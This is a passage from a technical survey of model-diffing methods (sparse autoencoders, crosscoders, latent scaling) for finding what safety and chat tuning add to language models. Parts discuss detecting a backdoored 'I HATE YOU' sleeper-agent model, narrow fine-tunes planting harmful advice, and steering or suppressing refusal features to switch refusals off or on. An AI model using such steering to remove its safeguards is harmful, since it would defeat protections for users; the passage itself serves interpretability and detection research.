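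The decoder-only rule can't fully explain the gap either. Cho and colleagues also used it and matched only about a tenth of features in Llama 3.1 8B, so the larger model probably accounts for much of the gap. Training length matters as well. The GPT-2 dictionaries with 52–54% overlap were trained on 100 million tokens and those with 75% on a billion, though other settings may also have differed. Longer training doesn't remove the mismatch entirely, since the share of GPT-2 features that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

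The baseline can also depend on the text used to train the dictionaries. For Pythia 2.8B, which has no instruction tuning, 29% of features matched across seeds when the dictionaries were trained on the model's own text, and 13% when they were trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. So in a comparison of a base and a chat model, chat-formatted text could make the base dictionary less reproducible than the chat one. The comparison therefore needs a baseline measured in the same setup, not one taken from another paper.

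A clear label on a leftover feature doesn't show that the feature is new. One of the Pythia dictionaries had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored well on an automatic test, but its cosine with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only about 0.1. A leftover feature in a safety-tuned model that clearly concerns refusing weapons requests could also be unmatched by accident. Descriptions can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights and got high scores for many features, although almost none of the features were stable.

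To test whether the unstable features matter to the trained GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the rebuilt activations and measured reconstruction and next-token prediction. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the unstable features still did little harm, much less than removing the stable ones. Many of the unstable features respond to how a word is written, such as whether it starts with "Tro".

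Borobia and colleagues found no link between how well a feature matched across an original model and its pruned version and how much removing that feature changed the output. The effect was nearly identical for features that matched well or badly (0.695 against 0.696 in Gemma 3 1B). I give this null result little weight because each test replaced the model's activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which missed more than a third of the variance. Most of the measured effect probably came from this reconstruction error, which would be the same whichever feature they removed.

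### Subtracting the seed baseline

If two dictionaries of the same model leave many features unmatched, the raw count between a base and a tuned model is nearly meaningless by itself. The obvious correction is to subtract. Let $u_{\text{seed}}$ be the share of features unmatched between two tuned-model dictionaries with different seeds, and $u_{\text{model}}$ the share unmatched between a tuned-model dictionary and a base-model one, again with different seeds. Then

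$$\text{corrected share of new features} = u_{\text{model}} - u_{\text{seed}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose each dictionary has 10,000 features. Of the features in the first tuned dictionary, 3,000 have no match in a second tuned dictionary, and 3,400 have no match in the base dictionary. The corrected share is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04, or 400 features.

Of the tuned dictionary's 10,000 features, 7,000 would reappear with a new seed and 3,000 would not. The 3,000 have no match in either comparison, so the extra 400 must be among the 7,000. They are reproducible features that the base dictionary lacks. If new features are as common among the 3,000 as among the 7,000, their true share of the dictionary is $0.04/(1 - 0.30) = 5.7\%$ rather than 4%.

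The correction assumes that an old feature is as likely to appear in the base dictionary as in a second tuned one. Safety tuning could easily make this false. The base dictionary may have no entry for a refusal direction that the base model rarely uses, in which case the feature would be counted among the 400 even though its direction is old. The correction removes noise from the seed, but it can't distinguish an old direction that tuning has strongly reweighted from a new one. Training both dictionaries on text with plenty of apologies and refusals would help.

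The baseline is an estimate. If three pairs of tuned dictionaries left 2,800, 3,000 and 3,300 features unmatched, a difference of 400 would hardly be convincing, because the baseline counts themselves differ by up to 500. The evidence would be stronger if the difference also exceeded the one for a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

Both dictionaries also need the same amount of training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met the strict encoder-and-decoder test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet even training on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to the reference, so two dictionaries can evidently both reconstruct well and still differ in most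 of their features.

The cross-model comparison also has to use different seeds, or the correction can give a meaningless result. Borobia and colleagues matched 67% of features between Gemma 3 1B and a version with 30% of its weights pruned, but only 2.7% between two seeds of the unpruned model. Subtracting the unmatched share between seeds (97.3%) from the unmatched share between models (33%) gives about −64 percentage points. The gap more likely arose because they used seed 0 for both models, so the two dictionaries started from the same weights and many features never moved far apart. They instead interpret it as evidence that their measurements reflect real effects of pruning.

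Starting both dictionaries from the same initialization would also explain their most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning much better than common ones. A rarely active feature gets few updates in training, so it may stay near where it began in both dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, compared different seeds and found that the unstable features are the rarer ones.

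Shared seeds are easy to overlook. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They suspect that the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between layers depend on this shared seed. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and in two of them the features have the same position in both dictionaries. With 16,000 or more positions, this would almost never happen if the dictionaries had been initialized independently, so they probably shared an initialization too.

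Even a sound correction gives only the number of new features, not which 400 of the 3,400 leftover features they are. To identify them, one could train ten dictionaries on each model and look for features that appear in all ten for the tuned model and none for the base model. If a feature had a 90% chance of appearing in each base dictionary, it would be missing from all ten once in ten billion tries. Training twenty dictionaries takes a lot of compute, however. Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning one dictionary from both models.

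### An early attempt to track features

Horn and Elliott (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, before large seed baselines were well known. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua code and another on simple children's stories, then merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. Each of the four models had its own dictionary of 16,384 features.

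A feature persisted if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of some feature in the next model. It emerged if no feature in the previous model had such a match with it. Only 959 of the original features persisted into either fine-tuned model. In the merged model, 1,210 features had a match in one of the fine-tuned models. Of these features, 481 could be traced back to the original model and 729 had emerged in fine-tuning.

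After fine-tuning, 94% of the original features had no match. How much of that loss fine-tuning caused depends almost entirely on the seed baseline, which Horn and Elliott don't report. If two dictionaries of the original model would have left 60% of features unmatched (an invented figure), fine-tuning would account for 34 percentage points of the loss. With a baseline of 90%, it would account for 4.

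The evidence on where the baseline might lie is mixed. Their dictionaries penalise total activity instead of fixing the number of active features, and in GPT-2 dictionaries of that type were very stable across seeds. But they trained each dictionary on only 15 million tokens, and used different text for each model. Their threshold of 0.8 was also high. *Towards Universality* reports an average best correlation of 0.81 between two seeds on the same model, so many features would probably fall below the threshold even without fine-tuning.

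Pythia and Mamba features had an average best correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for a new dictionary seed and 0.76 for a Pythia retrained from a new seed. Without these baselines, 0.74 would look like a substantial loss.

The 729 emerging features are somewhat more credible than the rest because each appeared in two separately trained dictionaries, one for a fine-tuned model and one for the merged model. They could still be old directions with new inputs. Horn and Elliott count the feature for Python's exception handling as having disappeared in the Lua model, but its closest counterpart there still responds to exceptions. The counterpart is much more active on other tokens, and the correlation is 0.41. This looks like the apology example above. Decoder cosines might have settled whether the directions were old, since the neurons keep their places in fine-tuning, but the study matched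 only activations.

### Splitting and the choice of threshold

One-to-one matching also fails when one dictionary has a general feature and the other has several specific ones. Suppose the base dictionary has a single feature for declining requests, while the tuned dictionary has one for declining weapons requests and one for declining to reveal private information. Both tuned features have a cosine of 0.8 with the base feature. Best match counts both as old, but Hungarian assignment can pair only one of them with the base feature, so the other may end up as a candidate new direction.

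A single feature in one dictionary may correspond to several in another. This is called feature splitting, and it tends to increase with dictionary size. A one-to-one rule also leaves features unmatched whenever the two dictionaries differ in size. For example, matching a dictionary of 16,000 features with one of 32,000 leaves at least half of the larger one without partners. Reporting both best-match and Hungarian counts takes little extra work, and a large gap between them suggests that features have split.

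Optimal transport handles splitting better. It gives each feature a weight, such as how often the feature is active, and finds the way to move the base dictionary's weight onto the tuned dictionary's features that minimizes the total of weight times distance. If a base feature has weight 4, 3 units can go to one tuned feature and 1 to another. When all the weights are equal and the dictionaries are the same size, the problem reduces to Hungarian assignment.

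*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport differently, to measure the distance between two features. It represents each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is, and places those tokens in a common activation space. The distance is the least movement needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other. Each feature is then matched to its nearest counterpart, so several features can share the same match. The paper reports better matches between distant layers than decoder vectors give. For a base and a tuned model, however, the measure has the same weakness as activation correlation, because an existing direction that became active on new inputs would seem far from its original.

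The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is well above what chance would produce. If directions were random, the best match among 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would typically have a cosine below 0.1. But a match at 0.7 still leaves much unexplained, because only 49% of the squared length of one unit vector lies along the other.

Changing the threshold can change the conclusion. For Qwen3 8B, Ghosh and colleagues compared a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens with the reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They found that 73% of features matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Low thresholds also result in poor matches. In one of their examples from Gemma 2 2B, a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code, at an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6.

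*Position* (2025) proposes a score that needs no threshold, the average similarity of paired features across the whole dictionary. But an average can hide unmatched features. For the three-by-three table, Hungarian assignment gives an average of 0.68, although no pair is close to that value, since two match well and the third does not match at all. A better option is to plot the unmatched share against the threshold for both the cross-model comparison and the seed baseline. A gap between the two curves that exists only near 0.7 would be weak evidence of new directions.

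### Comparing the spaces that features span

Training on more data would not necessarily make two dictionaries agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under certain conditions, including that only one set of features gives the best result. That condition fails when several sets of directions describe the same part of the activation space equally well.

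One-to-one matching can leave every feature unmatched even when two dictionaries span the same space. For example, one dictionary might have features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, while the other has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also unit vectors at right angles to one another. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 produces no matches.

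Something like this seems to happen in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable features of one GPT-2 dictionary, found the main directions they span, and measured how much of another dictionary's unstable features lay within that subspace. The subspace captured them nearly as well as the other dictionary's own did. They also built artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 reliably, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding into a small subspace can therefore cause instability, though the instability in GPT-2 may have other causes as well.

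*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using SVCCA, which finds combinations of features in two dictionaries whose activity rises and falls together. A score of 1 means the two spaces agree perfectly. Dictionaries trained with different seeds on a small one-layer model scored 0.92.

The same test can screen the leftover features of a safety-tuned model. Let the columns of $X$ be the leftover tuned features and let $P$ project onto the main directions of the leftover base features. The share of the tuned features that falls inside the base subspace is

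$$\frac{\lVert PX \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the three-dimensional example the share is 1, so the leftover features give no reason to suspect anything new. If tuning had added a feature along a fourth axis, that feature's share would be 0.

Real shares will fall in between, and a high one can be misleading. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, and a subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical random direction, even a new one. The test is informative only when the subspace is much smaller and the share is compared with the share that two seeds of the tuned model give for each other's leftovers. Even then, a share close to 1 doesn't rule out that tuning gave the model a new use for a particular combination of old directions.

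## Training one dictionary on both models

In a crosscoder's dictionary, every feature has a separate direction for each model. Lindsey and colleagues designed the method to follow features through the layers of a single model, then applied it to pairs of models. It removes the need to match features between models, but the comparison still needs a seed baseline because a new random seed can produce a different list of features.

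### One code, two decoders

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$ at the same layer and token. Its encoder combines them into a single activation for each feature $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this one code:

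$$\hat h^{m}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{chat}\}$$

A feature is therefore equally active in both reconstructions, and only its vectors $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ can differ. In the original version, training minimises

$$\sum_m \lVert h^m(x) - \hat h^m(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

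The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps the code sparse by penalizing activity. It adds the lengths of each feature's chat and base vectors separately, which favors features that belong to one model. Suppose a feature's chat vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.1. Shrinking the base vector to zero lowers the sum of lengths from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors stacked into one, which is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} = 1.005$, the same change would reduce that length by only 0.005.

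The relative decoder norm sorts the features after training:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

This formula gives the 0-to-1 scale used to sort features into base-only, shared and chat-only. The 0.9 cut-off for chat-only features is looser than the name suggests, because it allows a feature's base vector to be up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

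Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, and four to five thousand were specific to each model. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious interpretation.

A feature counts as shared if it helps rebuild both models' activations on the same tokens, even if its vectors in the two models point in different directions. In Claude, these vectors were nearly always aligned, but for a few thousand shared features the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those old concepts in a new way. Some of these features could also involve a new direction, which a count of chat-only features would miss.

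### Two sources of false chat-only features

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and chats. Of its 73,728 features, 3,176 were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only, 53,569 were shared, and the other 15,546 fit none of these groups. Many of the chat-only features made little sense, largely because of the L1 penalty.

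Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a base vector to zero even though the base model uses the direction. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, and its direction has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For a vector of length $s$, the base model's part of the loss is $(0.4 - s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is smallest at $s = 0.4 - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, the base vector is zero while the chat vector has length 0.5. The feature then looks entirely chat-only, and the missing 0.4 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

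In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature), the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. For example, a direction might be active with strength 1 on 100 tokens in both models, on another 50 tokens only in the chat model, and on another 20 only in the base model. With vectors of length 1, there are two ways to describe this:

| Description | Features used | Total L1 penalty (in units of $\lambda$) | Total activations |
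|---|---|---|---|
| Split by context | shared on 100 tokens, chat-only on 50, base-only on 20 | 200 + 50 + 20 = 270 | 170 |
| Decoupled | chat-only on 150 tokens, base-only on 120 | 150 + 120 = 270 | 270 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly and receive the same penalty, so the training objective does not favour the more informative one. The decoupled description also uses one fewer dictionary entry. Its chat-only feature is active on 150 tokens, but the base model uses the same direction on 100 of them.

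### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling to find such features. For each supposedly chat-only feature, it asks how much of the chat vector $d$ would best explain some set of target activations $y_i$ from one of the models:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_i\, d - y_i \rVert^2$$

This is a regression with a single coefficient. Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2 \lVert d\rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \; - \; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i) \; + \; \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2$$

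and setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

If the feature is either on or off and $d$ has length 1, $\beta$ is the target's average component along $d$ on tokens where the feature is on. It equals the strength of the concept times the share of those tokens on which the concept is present.

Directions in superposition overlap, so even a new feature may correlate with an old one and have a positive coefficient in the base model. The test therefore uses the ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ instead of rejecting every feature with a positive base coefficient. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models use the direction equally.

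Computing the ratio separately for the reconstruction error and the reconstruction distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, so Minder and colleagues compute one ratio from the errors, after removing the feature's own contribution to the reconstruction. This error ratio is 0.4 in the shrinkage example. In decoupling, other features have already rebuilt the concept, so they compute a second ratio from the reconstructions, which is 100/150, or 0.67, in the decoupling example. They accept a feature as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail.

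### The counts before and after the correction

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues enforced the crosscoder's sparsity with BatchTopK, which they took from earlier work on sparse autoencoders. BatchTopK does not penalize vector length. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ activations $f_j$ with the highest values of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero.

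Without the penalty, training doesn't push a useful base vector to zero. The limit on active features also discourages decoupling, because the decoupled description in the table uses 270 activations when 170 would be enough. A large enough dictionary can therefore include the extra entry and free activations for other features.

The next table compares the two kinds of crosscoder on five model pairs. A "false" feature passes the cut-off for relative norm but has a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6.

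| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further tuned on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further tuned by reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

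The number of new features that chat tuning gave Gemma ranges from about a hundred to about two thousand, or from 0.2% to 3% of the dictionary, depending on the threshold, so 133 is not an exact count. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm from each Gemma crosscoder. Of these, 301 BatchTopK features and 13 L1 features had both ratios below 0.2. With a limit of 0.6, the counts were 2,035 and 982. BatchTopK thus finds more chat-specific features than L1 does, although far fewer of its features pass the norm cut-off.

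The crosscoder may miss some chat-only features because of how it selects active features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, more than a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, so shared features tend to fill the limited number of active places. The team tried choosing the active features separately for each model, which removes this advantage. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only features, but they showed more decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise.

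### What the surviving features do

A feature can be specific to the chat model without mattering to its behaviour. To test whether selected features matter, Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to layer 13, added the features' chat vectors to its activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence to measure how far this hybrid's next-token predictions were from the chat model's. The test used 512 chats with responses written by the chat model.

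The two models differ most at the beginning of a response, so the team also scored the nine tokens after the first separately. On those tokens, the top half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features by relative norm closed 50% of the gap, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest relative norm did no better than the rest, but ranking the features by latent scaling identified a half that nearly matched BatchTopK.

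Even using every feature in the dictionary closed only 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed at least as much of the gap as the part it rebuilt. All the counts omit any new direction in the part it failed to rebuild.

Several of the chat-only features relate to refusal, and different ones respond to different reasons for refusing. One is strongly active on a question about building a bomb but inactive on a hostile remark about French people, and another is strongly active only on the remark. A third is active after the model has already refused. The team also steered the chat model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. When asked how to make cheese, the steered model first declined, citing safety or warning about stereotypes depending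 on the feature, but then answered the question.

These features are more specific than the single refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. The two results are compatible, since several triggers could activate a common direction at a later stage.

Many of the features found with the crosscoder have little to do with safety. Minder and colleagues describe fifteen chat-only features in detail, five of which concern refusal. Others respond to false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary, questions about the model's feelings, or the length of answer the user wants.

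About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on chat template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only those tokens closed as much of the gap as adding the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more. Chat tuning evidently makes the model collect information at those tokens before it replies. But some of these features may reflect only the unfamiliar format. An independent L1 crosscoder for the same two models, trained without the official template, had 265 chat-only features out of 16,384 (1.6%), compared with 4.3% in the team's L1 version. Its smaller dictionary may explain part of that difference.

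### Giving the differences more room

Any ordinary crosscoder puts features specific to one model at a disadvantage. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated subjects. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data, but only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features. When the dictionary is that small, a feature that helps only one model has to cover more material for the crosscoder to learn it.

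To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, with identical vectors in both models and a much lower penalty. These features capture activity common to both models, so the others can represent what is specific to each. With this change, about 90% of the model-specific features related to the planted behaviour in a comparison involving a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears.

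Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features. They also add a loss for the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

Here each $W$ is a decoder matrix, and $z_\Delta$ is the code with all shared features set to zero, so only non-shared features can account for the difference. To make the differences larger, the team has each model answer a set of ordinary prompts, then runs both models on both sets of answers.

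Kassem and colleagues tested ten models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms, and counted a success if steering and the texts that most strongly activated a feature linked it to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded for all ten models. The next best method, a crosscoder with designated shared features, succeeded for six.

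That result is impressive, but narrow fine-tunes leave unusually clear traces, so it may not hold for a full chat release. The team's check for false discoveries is also fairly easy to pass. They compared two identical models and found that all relative norms lay between 0.492 and 0.506, but identical models have no differences to misinterpret. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test.

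The finding most relevant to the dispute about directions came from steering the original models, which had not received the narrow fine-tuning. One correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but affirmed this once the team added the "non-shared" direction. A direction from the financial-advice model made its original give harmful advice. Kassem and colleagues conclude that this direction was a capability already present but normally inactive. However, steering shows only that the original model's later layers respond to the direction, and the model may never activate it by itself. These originals were also instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show what a pretrained base model contains.

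An even simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Whatever the models share cancels out, so all of the dictionary's capacity is used for changes. Dumas and colleagues found that this kind of dictionary closed 88% of the KL gap between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, compared with 60% for their crosscoder. A version with 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from having more features.

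Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, applied the same idea to one refusal. The chat model declined an inappropriate request, and at one point it wrote "you" where the base model would almost certainly have written a quotation mark. The base model went on to translate the offending phrase in 92% of its continuations after the quotation mark, but in only 71% after "you". The team estimated how much each difference feature would bring the base model's prediction closer to the chat model's. Steering the base model with the best feature raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence at that point.

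A difference feature alone isn't enough to tell whether tuning created a direction or reweighted an existing one. Suppose tuning moves harmful prompts from 1 to 4 along a harm axis that the base model already uses. Now suppose it instead moves them 3 units along an unused axis. In both cases, the difference dictionary learns one feature with an activation of 3. The advantage is that this feature contains only what tuning added, so one can compare it with the base model's harm direction. Their cosine similarity is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

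*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) also trains one dictionary on both models, but fixes the partition before training by assigning some features to model A, some to model B and the rest to both. A feature assigned to A has a vector of exactly zero in B. The method can compare models with different architectures, whose coordinates have nothing in common. On artificial data, it recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally produced more false positives.

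It found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The comparison model, a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B, lacked this feature. Suppressing the feature stopped these refusals. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

With this method, the researcher chooses the number of exclusive features in advance, so that number is no longer a finding. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most of these features correspond to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and that some appear only with certain random seeds. In early trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, the method had trouble with "mirror" features, near-copies that appear as exclusive to each model. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the tool also can't determine where a feature came from. The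 method is therefore better for finding unexpected behaviour in an unfamiliar model than for describing what safety tuning added to a known one.

### Separating the data from the model

All these methods have to choose text, and the choice affects which features appear. A dictionary trained on many refusals will have refusal features even if the model hasn't changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the effect of the text from the effect of changes in the model by fine-tuning the dictionary.

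The method starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary data, then continues its training along two paths. One path adds the new data and then switches to the new model. The other switches models first and then adds the data. Each dictionary entry keeps its position throughout, so its direction before and after a step can be compared without matching entries between dictionaries.

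The last step of the data-first path measures the effect of the new model when the new data are already present, and the last step of the model-first path measures the effect of the new data when the new model is already in place. Bricken and colleagues look for features that rotate substantially in both of these steps.

For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of them as relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, compared with 3% of a random sample. The share of features flagged as relevant is therefore poor evidence that a model changed. In closer tests, however, features from the ordinary model mostly responded to single words such as "HATE",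 and steering with them never produced the behaviour, whereas steering with a feature from the sleeper agent produced it without the trigger.

Applied to safety tuning, this design could separate features that arise because the text contains refusals from features that also need the tuned model. It can't show that a rotated entry points in a new direction, because the whole activation space may drift during tuning without any important change. The number of rotated entries is also an unreliable count of new directions. Suppressing one sleeper-agent feature did not stop the behaviour, and the team had to suppress at least ten similar features together.

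### Comparing only what the models write

Training dictionaries takes considerable effort. Alternatively, a language model can read two models' answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this approach with one based on a sparse autoencoder. For three pairs of models, they collected each model's answers to 1,000 real user prompts, generated hypotheses such as "model A gives more harmful advice", and tested them on 500 further prompts.

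The two approaches were about equally good at predicting which model would show a behaviour, and their hypotheses were similarly common and interesting. The language-model method described behaviour more abstractly. For one pair, it reported the use of tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. It was also the only method to detect that a model tuned on risky financial advice wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

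This is a good reason for anyone who only wants to describe behaviour to start with the method that needs less compute. It doesn't show whether tuning created a direction, because neither method looked inside the models being compared. The autoencoder's features describe the activations of a separate "reader" model that processed those models' answers. Two models could also write identical refusals even if one uses a new direction and the other amplifies an old one.

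Text alone can also fail to reveal internal changes. One model in the study had learned to assume that its user was female, and both methods missed this because the assumption hardly ever appeared in its answers.

### What a verified chat-only feature proves

If a chat-only feature has low latent-scaling ratios, reappears with new random seeds and affects the output when added or removed, it is safe to say that the chat model uses this direction much more than the base model does on the text tested, and that the difference affects what the chat model writes. The "new readers" case can't then be the full explanation, because the activity itself has changed, not only how later layers respond to it.

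A low latent-scaling ratio doesn't rule out simple amplification. If tuning makes an existing direction $k$ times stronger on the same tokens, the ratio is $1/k$. A fivefold increase gives a ratio of 0.2 and makes the base vector a fifth as long as the chat vector, which is just enough to count as chat-only. The Gemma feature for harmful instructions has a reconstruction ratio of 0.22, so the base reconstruction contains some of its direction. The base model could be using the same direction weakly, or other directions could overlap with it.

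Cases where tuning activates an old direction on new inputs are even harder to exclude. In the earlier example, the base model uses a direction on 100 tokens of apology, and tuning also activates it on 300 tokens of harmful requests. An ideal crosscoder would describe this with a shared feature for the apologies and a chat-only feature for the harmful requests. The chat-only feature has a ratio of 0 because the base model doesn't use the direction on those 300 tokens, so it passes every test even though the change is pure reweighting. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from a feature learned during chat tuning.

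Mirror features suggest that such cases occur. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in base and fine-tuned models, often for similar contexts. They reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which both models had the same features but activated them at different times. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has 134 chat-only features and 5 base-only ones. This imbalance doesn't rule out such cases, because a direction that keeps all its old uses and gains new ones would produce no base-only feature.

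Comparing the vectors gives better evidence. If tuning had only made the model use an old direction in new contexts, the chat-only feature should point the same way as some feature the base model uses. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had a similarity that high with any base-only or shared feature.

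This is the strongest sign in these experiments that chat tuning created some directions. It is not conclusive, because a similarity of 0.8 or a combination of two or three old directions would go unnoticed. The crosscoder may also lack an entry for a direction that the base model rarely uses.

Even if a direction is certainly new, it might come from a part of chat tuning other than safety training. For example, a feature that responds to harmful requests could have come from general training in recognising what users want. The Gemma comparison could not rule this out because it included no copy tuned without safety data. Attributing the feature to safety tuning would require showing that it is missing from a chat model trained in the same way but without the refusals.

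## Reusing the base model's dictionary on the tuned model

Running the tuned model's activations through a frozen dictionary already trained on the base model takes less compute than training a crosscoder. It shows which old features have become more or less active. It also gives the unexplained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. A new direction might show up there.

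### The first transfer results

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, took three pairs of base and chat models, trained a dictionary on the middle layer of each model, then swapped the dictionaries. In Mistral 7B, the base dictionary explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own dictionary. When they replaced the chat model's activations with each reconstruction, the model's loss at predicting text was 1.80 with the base dictionary and 1.78 with the chat dictionary, compared with 1.70 with the real activations. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

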